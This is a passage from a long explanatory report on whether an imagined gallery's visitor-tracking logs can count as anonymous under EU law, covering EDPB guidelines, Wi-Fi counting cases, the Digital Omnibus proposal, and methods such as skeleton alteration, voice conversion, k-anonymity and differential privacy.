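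The gallery's live tracking singles visitors out in this sense, so it involves personal data even if the gallery later anonymises the results. The gallery needs a legal basis for both the tracking and the anonymisation, and must tell visitors about both.

For the log to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone from it must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. A method of identification does not count if it is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or is effectively prohibited by law. The controller has to consider who might identify people, both inside and outside its organisation. The EDPB's list includes rogue employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, though which of these are relevant depends on the circumstances.

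The EDPB advises against relying on an organisation's lack of interest in identifying people, such as a gallery's visitors, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident. It does accept the assumption that most people will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not. In one of its examples, a media company assumes that nobody will break into the servers where it keeps the information needed to identify people. But its security is out of date and hackers have got in before, so the company has to improve its security and test the data again.

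A controller can assess the risk in two ways:

- The simplified approach ignores differences between the people who might hold the data. If anyone could identify a visitor by a feasible method, the controller treats the log as personal. This is easier, but the controller may end up protecting data that are legally anonymous.
- The contextual approach examines what each likely holder could do. It follows the law more exactly, but the controller may overlook somebody and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous.

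The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if a problem appears. Suppose the gallery keeps coded paths but no tickets or video. A friend who arranged to meet Marta at 14:05 could pick out her path, so the log is personal data under the simplified approach. Under the contextual approach, the gallery can ask whether such a friend is likely to obtain the log. The EDPB's example of a research institute with medical data supports the gallery. The institute accepts that its well-protected data might leak one day, but considers it extremely unlikely that the data would reach people who know the patients. The gallery could no longer rely on this argument if it published the paths on its website.

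### Why a contract is not enough

Buyers of behavioural data often sign a promise not to identify anyone. The EDPB says that such a promise does not count as a prohibition by law, since the parties can change or ignore it. The promise can support technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but it cannot by itself make data anonymous.

*Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, accepts that a contract alone is insufficient but finds the guidance underdeveloped. It argues that the law should give serious research environments more credit for combining contracts with access controls, separate storage of keys, logging and audits. It also criticises the long list of possible attackers, which may push cautious controllers to plan for the worst case, and the lack of clear rules about when to reassess old data.

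These complaints are fair from a hospital or research consortium that has such controls, but much weaker from a gallery that emails a spreadsheet of paths to a sponsor. Marta is not a party to the contract between the gallery and the sponsor, and she would probably never learn if the sponsor broke it.

In *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the law firm Stephenson Harwood considers the guidelines stricter in several respects than the position many organisations have relied on. It mentions their treatment of contracts as one reason to revisit existing data flows.

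### Why AI agents matter

The EDPB notes that most documented re-identification techniques already run in a reasonable time on ordinary hardware. Finding the other information needed is often harder, as it may be scattered across many places. The EDPB expects AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, to make the techniques easier to use and, where the sources are public, to make this search easier too.

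Suppose 300 people have posted pictures of the imagined installation online, and many of the posts show the time and the part of the room. Someone matching them with published paths by hand might need five minutes for each post, or 25 hours altogether, and few people would spend that long. If an agent can do the search overnight for a few euros, it is much harder to argue that the effort is disproportionate, even though the log and the posts have not changed.

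An anonymous log becomes personal data again if identification becomes reasonably likely, and whoever holds it is then accountable for how they use it. The EDPB therefore recommends leaving a safety margin when anonymising data and reassessing the data from time to time. If a gallery has already published its log, it cannot recall the copies, whatever a reassessment finds.

### Three criteria

The guidelines offer three tests for a dataset. If it passes all of them, the controller can consider it anonymous.

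The **no record isolation** criterion requires that the dataset contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single person. A record means everything in the data known to relate to the same individual, so all 36,000 frames of visitor 417's skeleton are one record. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of five patients listed by sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, which fails the criterion because every combination is unique.

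**No Linkage.** Nobody should be able to match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. In another of the EDPB's examples, a board game shop removes customers' names from its purchase records. The records still fail this test if someone can match them to lists of games that customers have posted on a public website.

Under **No Inference**, nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it depends on the data rather than general knowledge and using it could affect that person's rights and interests. If the gallery's log shows that most people who enter on the left never reach zone 11, the gallery may predict that the next visitor who enters on the left will miss it too. That prediction comes from a general pattern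 and would be the same without any one visitor's data.

The EDPB illustrates a meaningful inference with an app that records its users' precise locations. The app's operator removes the users' names and joins the locations into 24-hour tracks. One track shows someone in the same residential building from 20:00 to 08:00 and in the same commercial building from 09:00 to 17:00 every weekday. Anyone who reads the track can infer where this person lives and works, although neither address was in the data as such.

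A 20-minute track from one dark room does not reveal where a visitor lives. Tracks from a network of sensors across a shopping street or a railway system are much closer to the EDPB's example. The gallery's own log is also much closer if it includes the attendants, because they spend whole days in the room and the log would show their breaks, late arrivals and conversations.

### When a dataset fails a criterion

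A dataset that fails one of these tests may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate further. If a record is unique, the controller must find out whether anyone could use it to single out a person. PPC Land summarises the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing in the answers connects them to the person who wrote them, so the survey can still be anonymous.

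If somebody could link the data to another dataset, the controller has to apply the three criteria to the two datasets as if they were combined. If the problem is an inference that requires extra information, the contextual approach lets the controller ask who has that information. The data may then be personal for those people and anonymous for everyone else.

The gallery's paths are unique but nameless, like the cinema survey's responses, but they are harder to treat as anonymous because behaviour in a shared space leaves more traces elsewhere than an opinion does. Nobody watched the respondents form their opinions of a film, and probably no other record of those opinions exists. But other visitors and attendants saw Marta walk through the gallery, and a ticket scanner, a security camera or her own phone may have recorded part of the same visit. Each of these traces gives somebody a chance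 to link the log to her.

### Four versions of the gallery's log

The criteria give very different results for the same day in the imagined gallery:

| Version of the log | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton recordings | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Personal |
| Paths with random codes | Fails for many visitors | Fails if tickets, video or witnesses cover the same visit | Fails if someone can find a visitor's path | Personal for the gallery, perhaps anonymous for an independent recipient |
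| Hourly zone counts with large numbers | Passes | Passes | Passes | Anonymous |
| Counts that expose one person | Fails if a figure describes one person | May fail | Fails | Personal for anyone who can tell whom they describe |

It would be reckless for the gallery to sell skeleton recordings as anonymous. Every recording is unique, and somebody with another recording of the same person may be able to match the two. The joint positions can also reveal the person's height or an illness. A company with no other recordings may be unable to identify anybody itself, but it could hire someone who has them, and the EDPB requires controllers to consider foreseeable advances in technology.

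Whether a log of paths with random codes is anonymous depends mostly on what other data exists. As long as the gallery keeps its ticket scans or security video, it can identify people from their paths. Deleting these might make the log anonymous for the gallery, if the paths are also coarse enough and the log is secure. The EDPB holds that a dataset is anonymous only if identification is unlikely for every person in it, and that otherwise the controller must treat all of it as personal data unless it handles the identifiable records separately. Even in the most crowded version of the earlier calculation, about 186 of the day's 600 records were unique.

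An hourly count of 31 people in zone 7 contains no individual records, and nobody can work out from it what any one of them did. Such counts can be anonymous even though the sensor had to process personal data to produce them. The EDPB says that immediately anonymising data and deleting the originals weighs in favour of a controller that relies on legitimate interests, so an operator that needs only counts has a good reason to produce them inside the sensor.

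Aggregate figures can expose one person. The main danger is in small groups, but subtraction can also expose someone in a larger one. In the EDPB's example, a company reports that it pays its engineers a total of €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, receive €480,000 together, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

The gallery could make the same mistake with time. Suppose it reports that six people visited between 10:00 and 11:00 and stayed for 118 minutes in total. It also tells a tour company that the company's group, five of those six, stayed for 100 minutes in total. Anyone who sees both reports can work out that the remaining visitor stayed for 18 minutes, and the attendant may know who that was.

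A count can reveal something about everyone in a group without any subtraction. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which a manager sees only how many people chose each score from 1 to 5. If the whole team took part and nobody chose more than 3, the manager knows that every member is critical of the company. If four colleagues are the only visitors in an hour and the log shows that all four visitors left before the end of the film, their manager learns that each of them left early.

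A count of zero can also reveal something about a person. If one attendant is supposed to stand in zone 1 before the first visitors arrive, a count of zero there from 10:00 to 10:20 shows that she was somewhere else. The EDPB similarly points out that location data collected to plan better taxi routes also show when drivers take breaks, and so can relate to the drivers as well as to the cars.

### Counting phones in a square

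Two disputes about Wi-Fi counting show how these distinctions work in practice. A phone with its Wi-Fi on sends out signals that contain a MAC address, a 12-character code for the device. A sensor can count these addresses to estimate how many people are nearby. Repeated detections of the same address can also show how long someone stayed or whether they came back. The EDPB's guidelines treat a MAC address as something that can identify the phone and, through it, its user.

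The outdoor advertising company JCDecaux planned to put sensors in advertising panels at La Défense, a business district near Paris, and record the addresses of phones within 25 metres for four weeks. The software would remove the last character of each address, add a secret value called a salt, and convert the result into a code with a hash function, which always produces the same output from the same input. The French data protection authority, CNIL, refused permission in 2015, and JCDecaux went to court.

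The French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled against JCDecaux on 8 February 2017. It accepted that salting and hashing were meant to keep outsiders from reading the data, but found that JCDecaux could still identify people, connect records of the same person and infer things about them. JCDecaux wanted to measure how people moved around the square and how often they returned, and the court considered this aim incompatible with anonymising the data.

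Shortening the addresses would not have changed much. Each character has 16 possible values, so removing one leaves at most 16 addresses with the same code. Those addresses would normally belong to devices from the same manufacturer, which are unlikely to be in the same square at once.

The ruling predates the GDPR and *EDPS v SRB*, but its main argument still holds. An operator that wants to count how many different people came back this month needs a code for each phone that lasts the month, while one that only wants to measure how busy the square is can discard its codes every hour. Many phones now change the address they send out, which makes returning visitors harder to recognise, but an operator that relies on this to keep visitors anonymous has done nothing itself to protect them.

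In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the city of Enschede €600,000 over its use of Wi-Fi sensors to measure how busy the city centre was. A company working for the city had given each phone a code, and the authority argued that these codes made it possible to follow people over long periods and identify them from their habits. For example, someone who appears near the same shop every weekday at 8:45 and leaves at 17:30 probably works there. The EDPB's example of 24-hour tracks relies on the same reasoning.

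The city appealed, and the Overijssel district court annulled the fine because the authority had not adequately proved that the records were personal data. The court did not approve Wi-Fi counting in general. The Dutch authority had to prove its case because it was imposing a penalty, whereas JCDecaux had to satisfy the regulator that its data would be anonymous because it was asking for permission. A regulator imposing a penalty has to show how somebody could realistically identify people from the stored codes, and showing that a code is unique is not enough.

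The Canadian commissioners had also accepted that the scrambled phone codes in Cadillac Fairview's malls were not personal information. The disagreement is partly about what identification means. Scrambled codes protect people quite well if identification means finding out who owns a phone. But in the EDPB's guidelines it means distinguishing one person from others so that someone can treat that person differently, and a code used to recognise a returning visitor already makes this possible.

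### The proposal to narrow the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A separate part of the package, which has already become law, delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

IAPP (2026), a professional association for people who work in privacy, reproduces the proposed wording. It makes three points:

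- Information is not necessarily personal for every organisation just because one organisation can identify the person.
- It is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
- It does not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

The Commission said it was taking account of *EDPS v SRB*. Supporters want the principle written into the law so that organisations do not have to work it out from court judgments. In March 2026 the Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), which include Ireland, Spain, Poland and Sweden, warned that dropping the new definition would undermine some of the package's most important simplifications.

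Some advocates of reform doubt that new wording alone would achieve much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret the new exemptions just as narrowly unless the institutions changed.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposal in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wrote that it went further than the Court had, and that personal data should be defined by what they are, not by what they are not. Their most concrete complaint, according to PPC Land, was about later recipients. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court had recognised that data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to somebody who can identify people.

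Suppose the imagined gallery has destroyed its tickets and video and cannot identify anyone from its coded paths. It now wants to sell the paths to an advertising company that could match them with location data it holds from millions of phones. Under the EDPB's reading of current law, the sale involves personal data and the gallery needs a legal basis for it. Under the Commission's wording, the gallery could argue that the GDPR does not apply to the sale, although it would still apply to the advertising company. If that argument succeeded, visitors would have a claim only against the advertising company, which they had never heard of.

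This is a good reason to reject the third point. The first two are closer to what the Court decided, and opponents object to them mainly because organisations might exploit them. IAPP quotes Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, who said that companies in complex chains would find it easier to argue that data are "not personal" from their perspective. The campaign group noyb goes further in its *Ranking* (2026), saying that the original proposal would have taken even online advertising outside the GDPR.

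EU governments have sided with the critics on the definition. A compromise text dated 20 February 2026 deleted the Commission's wording, and France and Poland welcomed the deletion in their comments, which are collected with Romania's in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). On 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating position in the Council of the EU. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation.

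The proposal is still pending in December 2026, so the current definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*. The European Parliament must settle its position before final negotiations can begin. By mid-October, its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, by noyb's count, some of which would limit the GDPR's scope. Campaigners were still appealing to legislators in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), dated 19 November.

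## Methods of anonymising movement, video and speech

An operator that wants its log to meet the EDPB's three criteria can record less, or alter the recordings before it stores or shares them. Recording less is more dependable, because nobody can recover data that was never recorded. Altered recordings can be more useful, but many of the tests that seem to show they are safe only try a weak attacker.

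### Recording less

On-device processing keeps video off the gallery's server, where a thief might steal it, but the skeletons that a sensor sends to the server can still identify people. It also leaves the operator without the original images, so if the gallery discovers in June that its software has been failing to detect children since March, it cannot run a better version on them.

The gallery can partly check a supplier's claims by measuring the sensor's network traffic. At four bytes per number, skeletons of 25 people produce about 290 kilobytes a second, while 96 counts take up less than one kilobyte a day. Face templates are harder to notice because, at 512 numbers each, templates for all 600 visitors would add only 1.2 megabytes a day, about as much as a few seconds of skeletons.

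A low-resolution sensor never captures fine detail. If a ceiling camera has 640 pixels across a room eight metres wide, each pixel covers 1.25 centimetres. With 32 pixels, each covers 25 centimetres, so a face fits inside one pixel and an adult seen from above takes up two or three. That hides faces and probably most of what makes a walk distinctive, but it is still precise enough to follow someone through the 12 zones, and their path may be unique. An attacker can also combine many coarse frames into a sharper image, because a moving body falls slightly differently on the pixels in each frame. Replacing video with a depth camera or lidar doesn't give the same protection, since *MultiGait* found that walkers can be recognised from those sensors at least as well as from video.

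An installation can also adapt to its visitors without keeping anything about them. *From Personalization Potential to Interactive Museum Experiences* (Chizhik, Cokrlic and Rybakova, 2026) describes Écho d'Azur, a two-metre cube with a mirrored side. A camera films the visitor's face, and a neural network classifies the expression as fear, anger, sadness, joy or neutral. The mirror then turns into a screen and shows a one-minute video of water matched to that expression. A computer inside the cube does all the processing, holds the image only in working memory and discards it after classification. It does not identify visitors or create profiles.

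Other museum systems personalise by collecting more data. Chizhik and colleagues discuss an app for a museum in Palembang, Indonesia, that asks for the user's age, gender, origin, education, occupation and motive before it recommends a first room. Écho d'Azur's designers instead provided something for each of the familiar visitor types, which are named after animals. Fish can watch the large cube from a distance, butterflies and grasshoppers can wander between four smaller cubes with headphones, and ants can stay for longer sequences. Visitors choose for themselves, so the software doesn't have to work out which type they are.

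The face camera is the weak point of this design, because it brings in all the scientific and legal problems of emotion recognition. Chizhik and colleagues concede that the network may misread a neutral face, but argue that mistakes matter little when the only result is which of a few prepared videos plays. That seems right, as long as the system doesn't also record that the visitor was angry. But if accuracy matters so little, the cube could choose its videos by how close the visitor stands or how much they move, without analysing faces. The designers could still learn something about their audience by counting how often each video played.

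### Why the attacker in a test has to adapt

Researchers often test an anonymisation method by running recognition software trained on unaltered recordings on altered ones and reporting how often it still identifies the right person. The lower this rate, the better the protection appears to be.

Suppose an anonymiser makes every skeleton 10 centimetres taller. Recognition software that has visitor 417 on file as 1.68 metres tall now measures 1.78 metres and identifies the visitor as somebody else, so a test with this software would suggest that the anonymiser works. But an attacker who knows about the change can add 10 centimetres to all the reference recordings and identify visitors as accurately as before, because the alteration removed no information about who they were.

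Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2024) reviewed how researchers evaluate the anonymisation of biometric data in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They found that the evaluation methods often fail to show convincingly that people are protected. Researchers had adopted these methods uncritically from biometric recognition, where tests measure how well a system performs on ordinary data, but an anonymiser has to withstand someone who is trying to undo it.

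*SEBA* (2024), an evaluation framework that builds on this work, assumes a stronger attacker. This attacker knows the operator's anonymisation method and settings and has other recordings to train on, but doesn't know any secrets the method uses, such as a key. A gallery should expect an attacker like this, since it will probably buy its anonymiser from a company that sells the same product to others.

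### Blurred and synthetic faces

Blurring and pixelation average neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail from a face. If the software blurs only the face, the visitor's clothes, build and gait remain visible. The blurred area also retains some information about the face, because the averages differ from one face to another. In 2016 McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed that neural networks trained on obscured images could still recognise people in them.

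*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) used matching software to compare 1,400 original images of people with 5,332 anonymised ones. When the images were anonymised by blurring, the software's top match was the right person 9.4% of the time, but the blurring badly degraded the pictures. The software had been trained only on original images, so an attacker who trained on blurred ones might well do better. The paper also points out that acquaintances may recognise someone by their pose or build, which a method has to preserve to keep the pictures useful.

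A generative model can instead replace each face with an invented one that keeps the expression and head angle, so that the gallery can still study where people look. *Reverse Personalization* (2025) compared several such methods on 4,500 people from each of two portrait collections. Face recognition models often matched the new faces produced by two older methods, FAMS and LDFA, with the originals. A third method, NullFace, hid people's identities best but was worse than the paper's own method at preserving their attributes and image quality.

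Attackers can sometimes reverse the replacement. *HYDRO* (2026) warns that methods which push a face towards a chosen target identity are vulnerable to reconstruction attacks, which try to recover the original face. To make this harder, it adds random noise to the image and trains a model to produce a clean face from the result. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) deliberately makes its replacements reversible. In tests with three recognition models, the average cosine similarity between original and altered faces was only 0.03 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Reversibility might suit security footage that the police may need later. But a gallery that can restore the faces holds pseudonymised data, even if recognition models cannot match the altered faces to the originals.

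The gallery would also have to decide how long a visitor keeps the same invented face. If visitor 417 has one face throughout her visit, the video looks natural, but the face links everything she did, as an ID code would. Giving her a new face in every frame would remove that link, but her coat would still link the frames.

### Altered skeletons

Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, describe three simple ways to disguise recorded movement: adding random jitter, smoothing the motion and reducing the number of moments recorded. They showed 286 people recordings from the game Beat Saber, altered by 1 to 11 centimetres. Participants' ratings of the altered recordings, such as whether the movements looked inaccurate or delayed, explained their willingness to share a recording much better than the distance did. An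 artist who wants to publish visitors' movements should therefore show people the altered versions before deciding how strong the effect should be.

Jitter is weak protection if the software generates it anew for every frame. Suppose it moves each joint by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in each direction. If visitor 417 stands still for 30 seconds, the log holds 900 readings of each joint. Averaging them reduces the error to 5/√900, or about 0.17 centimetres, so the attacker can recover her height.

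In November, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, presented a method that learns how to alter a skeleton. It adds a correction to each of 25 joints in every frame, based on that frame and the earlier ones:

released position = recorded position + β × correction

β is normally 1, and a smaller value weakens the disguise. During training, the software competes with networks that try to identify the person, while other networks check that the person's action is still recognisable.

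The researchers tested it on laboratory recordings of 40 people performing 49 actions. A random guess at who is moving is right 2.5% of the time. One attacker trained on raw skeletons and used the resulting software unchanged. The other passed labelled recordings through the anonymiser and trained on the output. The researchers also compared MIRAGE with two earlier approaches. One corrects each frame separately, and the other transfers the movement to somebody else's body. These results all come from the same type of neural network:

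| | Raw skeletons | Frame-by-frame correction | MIRAGE | Transfer to another body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People identified by the attacker trained on raw data | 75.4% | 44.3% | 10.4% | 22.1% |
| People identified by the attacker retrained on altered data | 75.4% | 69.4% | 43.4% | 12.2% |
| Actions recognised by software trained on raw data | 89.1% | 88.7% | 37.0% | 75.8% |
| Actions recognised by software retrained on altered data | 89.1% | 88.7% | 83.9% | 55.4% |

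MIRAGE performed best of the three against the attacker trained on raw data, which identified people in about one recording in ten. The retrained attacker identified people four times as often, and another type of network, trained for longer, reached 49.3%. A gallery that had seen only the first row would therefore greatly underestimate how many recordings were identifiable.

Retraining the attack software did not help against the transfer method, which removes body proportions, the strongest fixed clue to identity. The retrained software was right 12.2% of the time, compared with 22.1% for software trained on raw data. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the gallery should plan for 22.1%. That is still much lower than the figure for MIRAGE, but the transferred movements are less useful for recognising actions. The method also needs a complete recording and a second person's skeleton,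 so it can't run live.

MIRAGE can alter skeleton data in real time. In a short test on a server's graphics processor, it took about 8 milliseconds per frame, well within the 33 milliseconds between frames. But it moves each joint by 21 centimetres on average, which would make the gallery's projections react in the wrong place. The artwork should therefore use the real skeleton in working memory, and the altered one should appear only in the log.

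Such a log is also hard to analyse with existing software, which recognises only 37% of the actions. Reducing β to 0.3 raised this to 77.7%, but the retrained attacker then identified people 59.6% of the time. With plain jitter of 5 centimetres, software trained on raw data recognised only 7.3% of the actions but still identified people 21.8% of the time.

Identification rates also varied widely between people. Across 12 recognition programs trained on raw data, the median participant's identification rate was never above 2.2%, but one program identified its most recognisable participant in 43.9% of recordings. For seven of the 12 programs, the same two people were the easiest to identify. Since the EDPB requires that identification be unlikely for every person in a dataset, a low average would not make the log anonymous.

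The attackers had only 40 people to choose from, and a gallery has many more visitors. In a separate test with 106 people, the retrained attacker was still right 36.5% of the time. Carr and colleagues conclude that nobody should call their method anonymisation when describing it to the people recorded.

### Converted voices

Voice conversion software changes the sound of a person's voice but keeps their words. It typically extracts the speech sounds, the pitch and a description of the speaker's voice, replaces that description with one of another speaker, real or invented, and generates new audio.

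The VoicePrivacy Challenge has compared such systems since 2020. The attacker has recordings of each speaker and the same anonymisation software, and trains on its output. The organisers measure privacy by the attacker's equal error rate, so here a higher figure is better, up to the 50% of pure guessing. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report on 36 systems from the 2024 edition. These are three of them:

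| Speech | Attacker's error rate | Words that speech recognition gets wrong | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Voice conversion that tries to keep emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Random mixture of voice conversion and re-speaking | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcription, re-spoken by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

With four emotions to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last system hides the speaker almost perfectly because it transcribes the recording and generates new speech from the text alone. The new audio therefore contains nothing about the visitor that is not in the transcript, so a gallery might as well store only the transcript.

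Some of the other scores were too optimistic. In a later competition, researchers attacked four systems that had scored at least 40% and reduced their scores to around 20%. Tomashenko and colleagues put the new scores just above 20% in one place and below 20% in another, but either figure means the attackers did far better than guessing. Other studies they cite show that the timing and rhythm of speech can still identify a speaker after anonymisation changes the voice.

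The 2026 edition therefore uses a stronger attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) describes attack software that trains first on about 9,000 hours of converted speech and then on the output of the system under attack. One of the organisers' example systems scored 34% in 2024 and now scores 21%, although the new test also uses a different mix of speaker pairs. A simpler system, which shifts the resonances of the voice without a neural network, scored 4.7%, compared with 3.9% for untouched speech, so it offers almost no protection. Speech recognition still gets one word in ten wrong on its output.

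The plan also includes results for French, Spanish, English and German. A system that transcribes the speech and generates a new rhythm for it scored 40.5% on average, but only 22.7% in English. Speech recognition got 22% of the words wrong overall. A gallery with international visitors therefore cannot assume that a system protects speakers of every language equally well.

Averages can mislead here too. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) tested systems from the 2024 challenge with a measure that considers the worst case as well as the average, and found leaks that the equal error rate had missed. The privacy tests also used audiobooks, in which one person reads aloud in a quiet room. Tomashenko and colleagues note that the methods do not yet apply directly to people who talk over each other, as they do in a gallery.

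The challenge requires systems to disguise each utterance independently, so that the new voice doesn't link one remark to the next. The gallery would link them again by labelling everything visitor 417 says as "speaker 1".

### Names in transcripts

Software can search a transcript for names of people, places and organisations, and delete them or replace them with neutral labels. This makes it harder to look someone up, but removing "Porto" from the earlier example still leaves the sister and the cello lesson. Tomashenko and colleagues likewise object that an attacker may infer sensitive information from the context after the names are removed.

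The software will also miss some names, particularly when speech recognition has misspelled them in a noisy room. If visitors say 200 names in a day and the software finds 95% of them, ten remain in the log. Deleting more words would remove some of these but make the conversations harder to follow.

A gallery that wants to know what people talk about could count topics as they come up and discard the text. The artist could then learn, for example, that visitors had asked 43 times how the piece works, without the gallery storing anybody's conversation. A researcher studying how two visitors reached an interpretation together would need the conversation itself.

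### Grouping similar paths

A dataset is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on the details an attacker might already know. If k is 10, a friend who knows when Marta arrived and which way she went finds at least 10 matching records and can't tell which is hers.

The gallery's paths need a lot of simplifying to reach k = 10. In the earlier calculation, which used four routes and arrivals recorded to the minute over four hours, 54% of the records were unique. If the gallery records only the hour of arrival, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, with an average of about 37 visitors in each. That is enough for k = 10 if the visitors are evenly spread.

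Some groups of visitors with matching paths will be too small to keep their members anonymous, so the gallery has to merge or delete those groups. This removes the most unusual visits first. If only three wheelchair users came one day and they all turned back before zone 11, their paths are likely to disappear, even though they might have been the most important for improving the room.

Longer paths are much harder to group. A room with 12 zones has about 1.9 million possible six-zone paths (12 × 11⁵), far more than the gallery's 180,000 visits a year. Popular paths would still form groups, but the gallery would have to shorten or delete many of the others.

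An attacker may learn something about Marta without finding her record if everyone in her group did the same thing, as with the four colleagues who all left the film early. Ensuring that each group contains varied outcomes reduces this risk, but the gallery then has to decide in advance which outcomes are sensitive.

Combining two releases can also single out one person in a group. Suppose the gallery gives a curator records grouped by arrival time and a sponsor records grouped by departure time, both with the exact number of seconds each visitor spent in zone 7. The friend knows when Marta arrived and left, so he can find her group in each release. If 94 seconds is the only value that appears in both groups, he has found her record, although each release was 10-anonymous by itself.

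### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a published result about whether a particular person's data went into it. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows and whatever software they use. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006.

Let D be the day's data with Marta in them and D′ the same data without her. A method M, which must involve some randomness, is ε-differentially private if

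Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible results, and for every such pair of datasets in either order. In other words, including or removing one person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If a friend thought there was a 50% chance that Marta was in the gallery, the published figures could raise this to at most 73%.

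Suppose the gallery wants to publish the number of different visitors in each zone during one hour. It first counts each visitor in at most three zones, chosen at random if she entered more. Removing one visitor then lowers at most three counts by 1 each, a total change of at most 3.

The gallery then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and becomes less likely further out on both sides. Its scale is the maximum total change divided by ε, so 3/1 = 3. The standard deviation is √2 × 3, or about 4.2, and 95% of the noise lies between −9 and +9. The same noise has very different effects on a busy zone and a quiet one:

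| | 80 visitors | 2 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation compared with the count | 5% | 212% |
| Range for 95% of published figures | 71 to 89 | −7 to 11 |
| Chance of a figure below zero | practically none | 26% |

A manager could safely conclude that the first zone was busy, but could infer little about the second except that it was probably quiet. This imprecision is deliberate, because someone could use an exact count of 2 to work out whether a particular visitor was there. The gallery can change negative figures to zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, but totals for quiet zones will then be too high on average.

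Counting each visitor in at most three zones can also make the figures too low. If most people walk through six, the gallery leaves out about half of their zone visits. Counting every visitor in all 12 zones would avoid this, but the noise would need a scale of 12 and a standard deviation of 17.

### How repeated releases use up the guarantee

When several differentially private results contain data about the same person, their values of ε add up in the worst case. A visitor who stays from 14:10 to 14:30 appears in one hourly report, so her total is 1. A visitor who stays from 14:50 to 15:10 appears in two, so her total is 2 and the factor rises from 2.7 to 7.4. An attendant who works all eight hours reaches a total of 8. The factor is then almost 3,000, so the guarantee offers very little protection.

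Repeat visits have the same effect. Someone who comes once a week and appears in one hourly report each time reaches ε = 52 in a year. To keep her annual total at 1, the gallery would have to add noise with a scale of 156 to every report. That noise has a standard deviation of 221, which would make a count of 80 useless. The gallery could instead publish fewer reports or stop counting each person after a certain number of visits, but the second option would require it to recognise returning visitors, using the kind of template it was trying to avoid.

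A tracking error can break the privacy guarantee within a single hour. If visitor 417 steps out and the software numbers her 431 when she returns, it may count her in three zones under each number. She then affects six counts instead of three, and her ε for that hour rises from 1 to 2. A gallery that promises ε = 1 therefore has to allow for tracking errors.

A dashboard that adds new noise to the same count at every refresh could do much more damage. The average of 100 refreshes has a standard deviation of only 0.42, so anyone who averages them can tell that two people were in the quiet zone. The gallery should generate the noise once, store the result and show everyone the same figure.

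The guarantee also applies to one person at a time. If a teacher brings 20 pupils and someone wants to know whether the whole class came, the relevant factor is e²¹, which is more than a billion. Differential privacy also protects only what the gallery publishes. The sensors still record everyone, and the original log has no noise added to protect people if it is stolen.

### Choosing a method for the imagined gallery

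The best method depends on what the gallery wants to do, and several of its purposes don't require a log of individuals at all.

| Purpose | Least revealing method that serves it | What it costs or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Make light and sound react to gestures | Process the last second or two on the device and store nothing | The gallery cannot analyse faults afterwards |
| Offer different experiences to different visitors | Design for a few behaviour types and let people choose | The room cannot adapt to one person's history |
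| Warn staff about crowding | Live counts from a low-resolution ceiling sensor | Counts become less accurate when people stand close together |
| Report busy zones to the public or a sponsor | Hourly counts with differential privacy | Figures for quiet zones are almost useless |
| Study common routes | Shortened paths in groups of at least ten | Unusual routes disappear, and a second release may expose people |
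| Find out whether wheelchair users can reach zone 11 | Ask a few volunteers to test the room | The sample is small |
| Learn what visitors talk about | Count topics on the device and delete the speech | The gallery loses the conversations |
| Find out whether people enjoyed the work | Ask some of them as they leave | Only some will answer |
| Study where visitors look | Replace faces on the device and store short clips | Clothes, build and gait can still identify people |
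| Train a model of human movement | Record volunteers or paid performers | They may move differently from ordinary visitors |

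## Consent from people in a shared space

Even an installation that stores nothing needs a legal basis for tracking people, and consent is the one most people think of first. A researcher can easily ask individual visitors to sign a form, as the team in Nancy did with 51 people, but getting an answer from everyone who walks into a dark room is much harder.

### What valid consent requires

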